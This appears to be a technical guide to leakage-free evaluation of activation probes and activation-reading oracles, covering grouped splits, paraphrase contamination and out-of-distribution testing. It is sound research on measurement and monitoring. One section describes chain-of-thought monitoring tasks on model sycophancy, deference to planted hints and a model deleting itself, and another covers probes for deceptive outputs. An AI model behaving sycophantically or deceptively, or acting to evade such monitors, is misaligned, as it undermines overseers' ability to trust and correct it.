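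Some activations are exact copies of others. In most language models, an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so prompts that begin with the same text have the same activations for that text. A thousand conversations that begin with one system prompt contain a thousand copies of its activations, apart from small rounding differences, and sampled answers to one prompt share activations until the first token that differs. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control experiment in which a probe should have found no difference between two models, since they had been fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty. The probe's AUC was close to 1.0 because the dataset contained identical vectors and a random split had put copies in both the training and test sets. Keeping each cluster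 of duplicates on the same side of the split removed the leak.

A leak can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of near-identical prompts. Only one prompt in each pair contained a statement that conflicted with the model's memory. A random split often put one prompt in the training set and its partner, with the opposite label, in the test set. The probe gave the partner the label of the prompt it had trained on, and its accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Keeping each pair together raised it to 0.56. Accuracy well below chance on a balanced test is a good reason to look for split pairs.

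### Making a grouped split

A grouped split keeps all the rows from one source in the same set. The order of the steps matters:

1. Decide which unit the claim is about, and give every source text an identifier for it, such as a document number or a person's name. Translations, edited versions and both halves of a matched pair get the same identifier.
2. Divide the identifiers among the training, validation and test sets, and save the list.
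3. Only then run the target model, save activations, sample answers and write questions. Copy the identifier onto every row. A reworded question keeps the identifier of the original.
4. Check that no identifier is in two sets, and compare activations across the sets to find duplicates that the identifiers missed.

A person or language model that writes questions before the data is split can carry facts from a test document into a training question. Splitting first also makes the division easier to preserve when someone rebuilds the dataset. For one experiment, Tong and colleagues chose which people to hold out by applying SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a fixed number, and checking whether the result was odd or even. Each person stays in the same set however many questions the researchers add later.

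Translations need particular care because a search for matching text won't find them. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses scenarios in Chinese and English and trains separate probes for each language, so that no probe trains on a translation of its own test scenario.

Items that mention two entities are harder to group. *Instantiation* (2018) uses pairs such as George Washington and "President of the United States". When that pair is in the test set, it deletes every training and validation pair that contains either half. It also divides the test data into many small parts and repeats the deletion for each part, because a smaller test set overlaps with fewer training pairs.

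### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher has four news articles about each of 25 companies. She saves activations at ten token positions in each article and asks an oracle three yes/no questions about each activation: whether the company is profitable, whether it is European and whether it is publicly traded. That makes 25 × 4 × 10 × 3 = 3,000 rows. She wants 1,800 for training, 600 for validation and 600 for testing.

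Each row shares its article, question and answer with nine others. If she splits the rows at random, on average 5.4 of the nine rows that match a test row will be in the training set. The chance that none of them will be is about $0.4^9$, or roughly 1 in 4,000.

If she splits the articles instead, 60 go to training, 20 to validation and 20 to testing. No article is now in two sets, but each test article has three companions about the same company. The chance that at least one of them is in the training set is

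$$1 - \frac{39 \times 38 \times 37}{99 \times 98 \times 97} \approx 0.94$$

because 39 of the other 99 articles are outside the training set. The oracle can therefore still learn most of the answers during training. To prevent this, she has to split the companies, with 15 for training, 5 for validation and 5 for testing.

| Unit she splits | Test rows with the same article in training | Test rows with the same company in training | Accuracy |
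|---|---|---|---|
| Row | Nearly all | Nearly all | 0.94 |
| Article | None | About 94% | 0.78 |
| Company | None | None | 0.61 |

All three splits have the same number of rows. If she wants to claim the oracle can tell whether an unfamiliar company is profitable, the relevant score is 0.61. For a product that follows these 25 companies in the news, the relevant score is 0.78. The 0.94 only measures how well the oracle does on more tokens from articles whose answers she already has.

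The company split's 600 test rows describe only five companies, so 0.61 is much less certain than it would be with 600 independent rows. The oracle also trained on only 15 companies, while the article split would have included nearly all 25, and the reduced variety may account for some of the drop. She could estimate how much by training another oracle on articles about only 15 companies and testing it on other articles about the same 15.

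### Fitting the other steps on training data

Most pipelines process the activations before the reader gets them, and these steps can also leak information about the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan list preprocessing and feature selection on the combined training and test data as two separate types of leakage.

Normalisation usually means subtracting the average activation and dividing by the standard deviation. The researcher should compute both on the training set and apply the same numbers to the test set. Tong and colleagues do this for every training fold, and do the same with principal component analysis, which compresses activations into fewer numbers. Normalisation uses no labels, so including test data in the calculation often leaks little when both sets come from one source. The leak matters more when the test set comes from another dataset, because centring that dataset on its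 own average can remove a difference from the training data that the reader would face in real use.

Feature selection uses labels, so it can distort the test result more. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, there are 100 examples, and the labels are coin flips. About ten of the 4,096 numbers will have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the labels, positive or negative, by chance. If the researcher picks those ten using all 100 examples and then splits the data, the correlations will partly hold in the test set too, and the probe will seem to work. If she splits first, she will still find numbers that correlate with the training labels, but they won't predict the test labels.

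Choosing a layer or a penalty strength is a form of feature selection. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had 100 examples and activations of 8,192 numbers, so its probe could fit any labels. It used nested cross-validation. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation trains on four-fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every fifth has been the test set. The nested version runs a second cross-validation inside each training portion to choose the penalty, so the data used to score the probe doesn't influence the choice. The paper also reran the entire procedure 200 times for each layer with shuffled labels. If any step leaks label information, the shuffled runs will tend to score above chance as well.

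The validation set should hold out the same unit as the test set. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) studied classifiers that decide whether one word names a kind of thing that another word names, such as "cat" and "animal". When the validation set shared words with the training set, tuning favoured settings that helped the classifier memorise words, and it did worse on a test set of new words. A researcher who splits the test set by company but chooses the oracle's layer using companies from the training set could make the same mistake.

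### When a strict split is too strict

Strict splits can use up a lot of data. When each word in the hypernymy dataset could appear in only one set, the researchers had to discard every pair that mixed a training word with a test word, which left 28,295 of the 70,679 pairs. Small datasets also leave few groups to test on. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) had only 28 phrases and trained its probes on 21 of them. A result from seven test phrases could easily depend on which seven they were, so the researchers drew many different sets of seven and averaged the scores. The average agreed with the result from their original split. Resampling like this, or cross-validation by group, lets every group serve as test data, but the sample is still small.

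*HyperLex* (2016), another dataset of word relations, reports an argument by Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan that strict splits are unrealistic and random splits should be used instead. In practice, a system often has to judge a new pair of words after seeing one or both of them in training. What it learned about each word is then legitimate evidence, and a test that removes this evidence will underestimate how well the system works.

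That argument is right for some uses, and it follows from Kapoor and Narayanan's rule. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how small drones move, takes the same position. It holds out whole flight recordings because its target is prediction on new flights, but it doesn't call random splits invalid in general. A probe that monitors a chatbot will encounter many topics and celebrities from its training data, so a split by conversation matches that use fairly well. An oracle that auditors use to uncover an unknown fact has no familiar cases to draw on, so its test needs to hold out both the fact and the fine-tuned model that contains it, even if only a handful of such models are available.

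The strictest split isn't always possible. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) points out that when activations come from whole sentences, it is hard to keep training words out of the test set, since almost any two sets of sentences share words. The few words that appear only in the test set are mostly rare. The paper instead measures memorisation by splitting the training sentences randomly in half, training the probe on one half, and comparing the probe's test accuracy on words found only in that half with its accuracy on words found only in the other. Both groups of words should be about equally common, so a difference in accuracy suggests memorisation.

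The researchers tried this with linear probes for parts of speech in a Czech-to-English translation model. With 50 training sentences, a probe on fixed word vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears, was 98.5% accurate on words it had trained on and 74.3% accurate on other words. A probe on the model's activations, which vary with context, scored 90.5% and 87.3%. With 30,000 training sentences, the gap for activations closed, with scores of 95.8% and 95.9%, but a larger probe still did 1.6 points better on familiar words. The same comparison works for people, companies or prompts. If a reader will be used on both familiar and new cases, separate scores for each let people estimate its accuracy on their own mix.

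## Writing training questions: why paraphrase does not separate training from test

An oracle's training set needs far more questions than people could write by hand, so researchers have language models write them. The model usually turns each seed, such as a persona, a labelled sentence or a passage of reasoning, into several questions, so ten thousand questions may cover only a thousand facts. Rewording makes it easy to produce test questions whose exact text never appears in the training set, but the training set may still contain their answers.

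### Where an oracle's questions come from

Datasets differ in how much of each training example a language model writes.

A language model wrote nearly all of the LatentQA data. Barez and colleagues say that a proprietary model produced both the control prompts, such as the instruction to imagine being a pirate, and the question-answer pairs. Bauer and colleagues identify the model as o1. Pan and colleagues instructed it not to write questions that give away their own answers, and warned it about some of its tendencies. For evaluation, they used the same procedure to make 500 control prompts, leaving out any already in the training data.

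Karvonen and colleagues took most of the texts and labels for their classification questions from existing datasets. The language model only reworded question templates, such as "Is this article about Sports?" with a blank in place of the label. Two of the sources already had true and false examples. The others had only correct labels, so the researchers substituted a wrong label in a random half of the examples. For example, a Dutch sentence about a sponge is paired with the question "Is this text written in English?" and the answer "No".

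They made the questions for the held-out tasks in the same way, and asked about every test example in three randomly chosen wordings. This averages out some of the effect of phrasing, but the separation between training and test comes from using different datasets. Even different datasets don't guarantee different questions. One training task uses the question "Am I reading about a male person here?" and one held-out task uses "Is this person a male?" about historical figures. A good score on that held-out task is evidence that the oracle can handle new people, but not that it can handle a new kind of question.

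Bauer and colleagues think LatentQA encourages vague answers and guessing. Its questions are about details of a complicated prompt, and the answers, they think, are often hard to retrieve from the activations. They instead use the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the chain, cuts it in two and writes a question about the second part, while the oracle receives activations only from the first. In an invented example, the first part ends just before the target model writes that it has miscounted, and the question is what the model will do next.

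The instructions are to write questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. In a workshop abstract, Bauer and colleagues call the first aim targetedness, meaning that text inversion shouldn't be enough, and the second solvability. They pursue solvability by using text that the target model wrote itself. Switching to this dataset produced the largest single gain on their benchmark.

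Hiding the second part of the chain from the oracle during one question doesn't make that part held-out. A researcher can cut the same chain in several places, and several chains sampled from one maths problem will often reach the same answer. The oracle may train on a question about how one solution ends, then be tested on a reworded version of that question with activations from another solution. All the questions from one problem therefore belong in the same set. Bauer and colleagues also advise reading the data by hand, because they found that language models are not very good at writing or judging questions for oracles.

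### What a reworded question can test

Suppose a researcher has a model reword the questions in a benchmark and adds the results to an oracle's training set. Test data has still leaked into training, and rewording does even less to prevent this for an oracle than for an ordinary language model. If only the question changes, the target model still processes the same text, so the oracle trains on the same activations it will be tested on, paired with the same answer. Rewording the text as well does change the activations, but perhaps not by much. Embedding models, which use a transformer to turn a text into a single vector, tend to give paraphrases similar vectors, and the target model's own activations may well be similar too.

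A researcher can also make a test by rewording the training items. This tests only whether the reader copes with new wording, which is legitimate as long as the researcher describes it that way. *Specification Oracles* (2026) does this openly. In that paper, "oracle" means a model that learns a set of facts, not a reader of activations. The paper has several forms of question for every fact and divides the forms among training, development and test pools. It states that the split isn't meant to limit which facts the model can learn.

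Paraphrasing training questions to make a test set produces the same kind of data as paraphrasing test questions to make a training set. Either way, each test question has a training question about the same fact, and the files don't show which was written first. A score on such data can be evidence that the oracle understands other ways of asking, but not that it can extract facts it hasn't trained on.

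Researchers can also create this overlap by accident, by rewording first and splitting afterwards. Suppose a dataset has ten wordings of every fact, and 80% of the rows go to training at random. A test question's fact is absent from training only if all nine of its other wordings also went to the test set. The chance of that is

$$0.2^9 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 5 in 10 million. On average, 7.2 of the nine other wordings are in the training set. If there are 1,000 facts, the test set has 2,000 questions, and the expected number about an unseen fact is 0.001. Using fewer wordings doesn't help much, since with three per fact the chance is still only $0.2^2$, or 4%. A grouped split, with the facts divided before anyone rewords them, avoids the problem.

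A search for exact copies would find nothing wrong with the random split. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a dataset with a similar fault. Its creators held out whole families of rows, and their automatic check correctly reported that the two sets shared no family or exact text. But all 114,321 evaluation rows used a phrase that was in the training set, and the phrase indicated the label. The same check recorded this overlap, but nobody read that line of the output.

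### One generator for both sets

Even if a researcher splits the facts properly between training and test, the same model may write both sets of questions from the same prompt, as with the 500 evaluation prompts for LatentQA. The two sets then share a style and have the same common answers, so any hint that gives away the answers in training will also work in the test.

Balancing the answers doesn't remove every hint. In this invented example, a task asks whether a text mentions a particular city. There are 100 cities, each text mentions one of them, and 10% of the texts mention London. For half the texts, the question names the right city. For the other half, it names one of the 99 wrong cities, each with equal probability. "Yes" is the right answer exactly half the time overall, but among the questions that name London, the share with the answer "Yes" is

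$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times \frac{1}{99}} \approx 0.92$$

Because London is common among the right cities and rare among the wrong ones, an oracle that learns to answer "Yes" to every question about London will be right on 92% of them, in training and in the test, without using the activations. If the researcher instead picks wrong cities in proportion to how often they appear in the texts, this accuracy falls to about 52%.

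Karvonen and colleagues say they substituted a random incorrect label but don't say how they weighted the choice, so it is unclear whether their questions contain this hint. Asking the questions without the activations would test for it. Researchers can also have a different model write the test questions from a different prompt, although two language models may write questions in some of the same ways.

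### Separating new facts from new wordings

To find out whether an oracle depends on familiar facts or on familiar wordings, a researcher can hold out both. Suppose she has ten question templates that work for every fact. She sets aside a random fifth of the facts and two of the templates, and uses neither in training. She also keeps back some combinations of a training fact with a training template, so that she can test familiar material without reusing training rows. Every test question then belongs in one cell of a grid. The accuracies here are invented:

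| | Wording used in training | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fact used in training | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| New fact | 0.66 | 0.62 |

New wording lowers this oracle's score by 3 or 4 points (the difference between columns), and a new fact lowers it by 27 or 28 (the difference between rows). The oracle handles rephrasing well but depends heavily on facts from its training. For an auditor who wants to uncover unknown facts by asking questions in her own words, the relevant score is 0.62. A random split of the dataset's rows would have put nearly all the test questions in the top left cell and produced a score of about 0.93.

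Another oracle might score 0.93 and 0.71 in the top row and 0.88 and 0.67 in the bottom row. It would do fairly well on new facts but poorly on unfamiliar phrasing, so training it on more wordings might help.

With 200 questions in each cell, the standard errors in the first grid are between 0.02 and 0.035, so the drop from new wording could be due to chance, but the drop from new facts could not. If several of the 200 questions concern the same fact, the real uncertainty is larger. The grid also needs templates that recur across facts. When a language model writes each question from scratch, as for LatentQA, few questions will have exactly the same wording, and the researcher has to make a looser comparison, such as between questions from the same generator and questions from a different one.

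Familiar items may also score higher because they are easier. *Our Own Jev* (2026), a paper on training language models as judges, found that 56 of its 200 held-out sessions overlapped the training data. On one of the tasks, a model that had not been trained on any of the sessions scored 83.9% on the overlapping ones and 68.1% on the others. Removing the overlapping sessions lowered the trained judges' accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.8 points, and some of that drop was presumably because the remaining sessions were harder. Choosing the held-out facts at random makes such differences in difficulty less likely. Scoring an untrained reader on the same four cells would show how much of the gap existed before training.

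Overlap between training and test questions doesn't always raise accuracy. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tests a model on medical questions that require chaining two to five facts, and deliberately lets some facts appear in both training and test questions. Accuracy was 82.0% on test questions that shared no facts with training and 78.4% on those that shared a chain of three. The comparison is weak because only 1% of the test questions were in the second group. Knowing part of a chain also doesn't answer the whole question, whereas many questions for oracles concern a single fact, which a reader can answer from memory if it saw that fact in training.

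### Evidence from language-model benchmarks

No published study appears to have directly measured how much reworded test items raise an oracle's score. The PersonaQA experiments come closest, but their reader learned facts from biographies and interviews, not from reworded test questions. A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect by training two oracles on the same data, except that one also gets rewordings of half a benchmark, and comparing their scores on each half. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, this would take about 20 hours on one H100 GPU.

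In the meantime, the evidence comes from ordinary language models. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword the test questions of three benchmarks, then trained other models on the results. These are the scores, in per cent, of the 13-billion-parameter models on the original test questions:

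| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general and academic knowledge) | Llama 2 | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM-8K (school maths) | Llama 2 | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Translating the MMLU questions into Chinese separated training from test hardly any better than paraphrasing them. A model trained on the Chinese questions and answer options scored 80.9% on the English originals. However, the MMLU models trained on the reworded test set 16 times, so these scores show how bad leakage can get, not what a few stray duplicates would do.

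Yang and colleagues also found unintended leakage in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples written by an OpenAI model. It contained rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The model may have memorised the benchmark, or it may have independently written common exercises that HumanEval also includes, such as adding up the numbers from 1 to n. Either could happen when a language model writes questions for an oracle, even if it never receives the test set.

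By 2025, several studies had confirmed that training on reworded copies of test items raises scores on those items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) also tested items that had not been copied. They call a training item a "semantic duplicate" of a test item if it is worded differently but poses the same underlying problem, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, whose training data is public, on semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves.

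On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the duplicated half and the other half, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, exact duplicates added 17 points on the duplicated half and 9 on the other, while semantic duplicates added 2 and 7. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them had almost no effect, so similar subject matter doesn't explain the gain on MuSR.

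Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gains extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to similar benchmarks. They estimated that semantic duplicates naturally make up about 4 in 10,000 training items. Even at that rate, accuracy on held-out MuSR items rose by 10 or 11 points.

If oracles behave in the same way, an oracle trained on one generator's questions could improve equally on that generator's questions about familiar and new facts. In the grid of facts and wordings, the gap between the rows would then be close to zero, yet both rows would overestimate how well the oracle answers questions written by anyone else. Detecting this requires test questions from another source.

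The evidence for shallow generalisation isn't conclusive. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo scored 28%, compared with about 24% for random guessing, so it might have missed a real improvement in reasoning. It is also legitimate for a model to get better at a type of problem by practising it. But if the practice was on one generator's questions, the score isn't enough to show a general ability to read activations.

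### Finding reworded duplicates

Researchers who inherit a question set often don't know which seed each question came from, so they have to search for duplicates. The oldest filters look for shared text. OpenAI flagged any run of 13 shared words for GPT-3 and any run of 50 shared characters for GPT-4. Embedding filters turn each item into a vector and flag pairs whose cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the vectors' directions match, exceeds a threshold. Model-judged filters use an embedding search to find the training items closest to each test item, then have a language model decide whether each pair is a duplicate.

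Yang and colleagues compared the filters on 200 pairs from each of three MMLU subjects, half of them rewordings and half random pairs. They scored each filter by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates) and recall (the share of duplicates that the filter flags). The ranges cover the three subjects.

| Filter | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
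|---|---|---|
| Ten shared words in a row | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-QA embeddings | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Language-model judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The zeros for word overlap arise partly because the rewording procedure discarded any version that an overlap filter could still detect. Embedding filters are difficult to use mainly because the right threshold varies by subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 might suit abstract algebra but would miss rewordings in sociology, while a threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

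Filters did far worse on the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in real training data. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the duplicates of CodeForces programming contest problems and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. One embedding filter removed 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates.

These results differ from the earlier ones partly because Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training item as a duplicate if it poses a more general problem or supplies the key insight. Such items can look quite different from the test item. The Olmo team had also already filtered its data, which presumably removed some of the easier cases.

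The language-model judge made mistakes too. Measured against human labels, it recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent pairs, but when the test problem was only a part or special case of the training item, it missed 30.4% of CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of MBPP pairs. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, if the judge checks 100 candidates for each test item, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.945^{100}$, or more than 99%, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. False alarms matter when reporting how much of a benchmark has leaked, but much less when cleaning an oracle's training data, because deleting a few thousand clean rows from a million does little harm.

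Checking more than the closest match also helps find duplicates. The closest match was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches. Yang and colleagues checked only one CodeAlpaca match for each HumanEval problem, so they may have missed some rewordings.

For oracle data, a filter that compares only the questions will flag two rows that ask "Is this statement true?" about different statements, and it will miss two differently worded questions about the same text. The comparison should therefore cover the text that the target model processed and the fact in the answer. It should also include training data without labelled questions, such as context-prediction examples, since some of their texts could also be in a test set.

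*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compares each of 110 test questions with 174 training questions and with 2,564 subtitle passages from the training videos. No pair reached 0.8 on any of the paper's similarity measures. This rules out near-copies, but all the measures are based on the words in the two texts, so a thorough rewording could score below 0.8 on every one.

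### When rewording helps

Rewording is still useful when all the seeds come from the training set. An oracle trained on only one form of a question may come to depend on that form. Bauer and colleagues report that several of their metrics are sensitive to how they phrase the question, though AUC is less sensitive than accuracy.

Target models can be sensitive to the form of a question too. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on their version of PersonaQA and asked the models directly, without an oracle, about the people in it. Accuracy was over 80% on open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but only about 55% on yes/no versions, where guessing would give 50%. If an oracle also fails on the yes/no version, the oracle may be sensitive to the wording, or the activations may not contain the fact in an easily usable form.

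Neither paper compares an oracle trained on many wordings with one trained on a single wording, so nobody knows how large the benefit is. Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle generalised poorly when they always took the activation from the same token position, so they varied the position at random. Varying the wording may help for the same reason. The benefit would appear in the new-wording column of the grid and would be most convincing in the row for new facts.

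Rewording can also change the right answer. If a model turns "Is this a positive review?" into "Is this a negative review?", every label for that template has to be reversed, and a mistake there affects thousands of rows. Each task has only about 20 templates, so a person can check them all.

Test questions can have several wordings too, as long as their seeds stay out of training. Averaging over the wordings makes the score depend less on any one phrasing, but it doesn't make the test larger. Each held-out dataset in Karvonen and colleagues' evaluation has 250 examples with three wordings each, which gives 750 answers about only 250 texts. The standard error should be calculated from the 250 texts, after averaging the three answers for each.

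## Testing a probe on data it was not trained on

A probe is trained on one fixed question, so its training data can't contain reworded test questions. The main risk is that it learns a shortcut, such as length or topic, that also works on test data from the same source. Researchers therefore test a finished probe on at least two datasets, one from the training source and one from elsewhere.

### The order of the steps

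Once the researcher has split the data by group, there are five steps:

1. Fit a probe on the training set for every combination of layer and regularisation strength (the size of the penalty on large weights).
2. Score all of them on the validation set and keep the best. On the same set, choose the threshold above which the probe answers yes.
3. Freeze the layer, the weights and the threshold.
4. Score the frozen probe once on an in-distribution test set and once on an out-of-distribution one.
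5. Put two baselines through the same steps on the same examples: a classifier that gets only the text, and a language model prompted to read the text and give the label.

The validation score can't replace the test score, because picking the best of many probes partly selects for luck. If 50 probes gave independent random answers on 58 balanced validation examples, the best of them would get about 65% right on average.

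Validation data from the training source contains the same shortcuts as the training data, so it can favour a layer or method that exploits them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests that probes on early layers may detect surface features, such as whether a sentence is negated, and generalise poorly to other tasks. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an older study of Llama 2, found that linear discriminant analysis, one way of fitting probes, did better than simpler methods on the training source but worse on other datasets. A researcher who compared these methods only on the training source would have chosen linear discriminant analysis.

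One remedy is to validate on a third source, used for neither training nor testing. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) comes close to this. It trains probes on simple true and false facts, tests them on ten deception datasets, and picks the best all-round probe using 50 examples from each of three of those datasets. It excludes these examples from scoring, so all the test examples are held out, but only seven of the datasets are. The paper also reports the best probe for each dataset, chosen by running every probe on that dataset, so those scores are upper limits rather than held-out scores.

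In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) show how to run the prompted baseline. For example, they asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained harassment and used the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". Probes beat this baseline when they had enough training data, most clearly at detecting wrong answers to factual questions.

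For that task, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. The label therefore depends only on the question. Splitting the answers at random would have let a probe reuse a question's label from training, so they split by question. Even then, a probe could succeed by detecting that a question is obscure, without extracting anything about the answer. A text classifier given only the question would test for this.

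Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on conversations and tested them on single passages. Some scores were higher out of distribution than in distribution, perhaps because the test sets differed in difficulty. Comparing probes with baselines helps check this too, since an easier test will often raise the baseline scores.

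### Nine tasks about chains of thought

Ivanova and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their March 2026 testbed. They wanted tasks on which a language model that only reads the chain of thought does not do well, so that better methods could show an improvement.

| Task | What the method must predict | Main source → new source |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning termination | Whether Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning within 100 tokens | Shared maths test (see below) |
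| Self-deletion | Whether a frustrated Gemma 3 27B will use a command to delete itself | Shared maths test |
| Follow-up question | Whether the reasoning will raise or lower the confidence the model later reports | Ethical dilemmas → maths |
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's stated opinion swayed the answer | Moral judgements → sarcasm |
| Professor's hint | Whether the model deferred to a "Stanford professor" | Mostly dilemmas → physical common sense |
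| Atypical answer | Whether the model rarely gives this answer | Mostly dilemmas → physical common sense |
| Atypical length | Whether the reasoning is longer or shorter than usual for the prompt | Maths → chemistry |
| Answer entropy | How undecided the model is partway through | Mostly science → medicine, logic, reading and others |
| Compression | Which sentences to keep in a shortened chain | Seven mixed datasets |

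The first seven tasks have yes/no labels. On these, the researchers tested a linear probe, an attention probe, and a probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, few of them active at once. The text-only classifier used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that few texts contain. The researchers prompted GPT-5.2 as the monitor, with or without a few labelled examples, and it gave either a yes/no answer or a score from 0 to 100.

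For each probe, they ran 50 trials with different settings, kept the trial with the best validation score, and then tried 99 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. The score was

$$\text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of positive examples that get a yes, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of negative examples that get a no. A method that says yes at random with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$ on average, which is at most 0.25, the testbed's chance level. A method that always says yes scores 0, even though it gets every positive example right. The score therefore punishes a badly placed threshold severely, so the researchers reported AUC as well.

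### Predicting when the model will stop reasoning

Qwen3-32B often checks a finished answer repeatedly. In one example it checked the same maths answer 13 times without changing it, so text that sounds like a conclusion is a poor sign that the reasoning is about to end.

To label a test example, the researchers cut a chain of thought and had Qwen continue from there 50 times. The label is "yes" if at least 45 continuations stopped reasoning 20 to 60 tokens later, and "no" if at least 45 went on for more than 200 tokens. They discarded examples that met neither condition, so the test provides little evidence about moments when the model could go either way. They made each cut just before a passage where Qwen states a final answer, which makes the negative examples look like endings too.

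Generating fifty continuations per example takes a lot of compute, so the training sets use a simpler label taken from a single chain. A cut 25 to 55 tokens before the end of the reasoning is labeled "yes", and a cut at least 300 tokens before the end is labeled "no". This made training sets of 46,160 examples practical, while the test set has only 58. Guessing on a balanced test of that size scores about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.07, so small differences between methods mean little.

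Length is the obvious shortcut, because chains that are about to end tend to be longer. Suppose 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones were longer than some cutoff. A rule that labels every chain above the cutoff positive would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The researchers put equal numbers of positives and negatives in every 500-token range of length. The same share $q$ of each class then exceeds any cutoff between two ranges, so the length rule scores $q(1-q)$, no better than guessing.

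Balancing the classes within each prompt adds less protection than keeping the test prompts out of the training data. With 58 examples and a pool of 80 prompts, many prompts supply one example or none, and a prompt with a single example meets the balancing rule automatically.

On its other tasks, the testbed scores one probe both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, using the same threshold, which is tuned on the in-distribution validation set. For this task, it instead trains a separate probe on each of the two training sets and scores both on the same maths test set. The in-distribution probe's threshold is tuned on 58 maths examples, and the out-of-distribution probe's threshold is tuned on 44 chemistry examples.

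No test data leaks into training this way, but the gap between the two scores no longer measures how one probe performs on new data, because it also depends on how varied the training sets are. The maths set is the less varied one. The sparse-autoencoder probe and TF-IDF did better when trained on the other datasets, which Ivanova and colleagues attribute to those datasets' diversity. Self-deletion has the same design. In a footnote, the researchers say they wouldn't choose this design again and plan to rerun the experiments with one training set and two test sets.

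### How the methods ranked

On reasoning termination, every kind of probe had an out-of-distribution AUC above 0.90, while the GPT-5.2 monitors scored below chance. Much of that failure came from a bias towards answering "yes". The monitors that gave scores from 0 to 100 flagged 93% of the out-of-distribution examples as positive. With balanced classes, a monitor that flags this many examples gets at most 14% of the negatives right, so its score can't exceed 0.14 however well it ranks the examples. The researchers tried only GPT-5.2 at medium effort with a few prompts, and don't claim that no monitor could do the task.

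Across the seven yes/no tasks, the probes and TF-IDF slightly outperformed the monitors out of distribution. By median score, TF-IDF and the attention probe were clearly above chance, and the best monitor was the one given labelled examples and asked for a numerical score. By average score, all three probes and TF-IDF beat all the monitors. But there were only seven tasks, and the trained methods led most on reasoning termination and self-deletion, the two tasks with the unusual design. The comparison also favours the trained methods because they had hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the monitors had a handful or none.

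The ranking of the methods changed from task to task. On the professor's hint task, the monitors scored highest in distribution, at 0.77. On the new source, the monitor without examples fell to 0.46 and TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40, while the attention probe rose from 0.60 to 0.67. On atypical answers, TF-IDF was at chance throughout, going from 0.246 to 0.241, though the post calls it the most stable method because it kept 98% of its score.

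*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the version for an ICML 2026 workshop, adds human reviewers, a language-model agent with interpretability tools, and optimised prompts for the monitors. No method was best overall, and monitors and humans often did no better than chance. An ensemble chosen by in-distribution scores and then tested out of distribution beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

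### When word counts do as well as a probe

A TF-IDF classifier ignores word order and doesn't use activations. If it matches a probe's score, vocabulary alone predicts the labels equally well, so the probe's score is not evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the text. The probe may still be detecting something else, since two classifiers with the same score can make different mistakes. A researcher can check by training a third classifier on both the word counts and the activations. If it does no better than the classifier trained on word counts alone, the activations added nothing that this third classifier could use.

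Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting a probe's score relative to two others. The floor is the score of a classifier that gets only simple features of the input, such as short runs of words or letters. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, which Garg sets to 1 for most published probes because it is unknown. The share of the available room that the probe covers is

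$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

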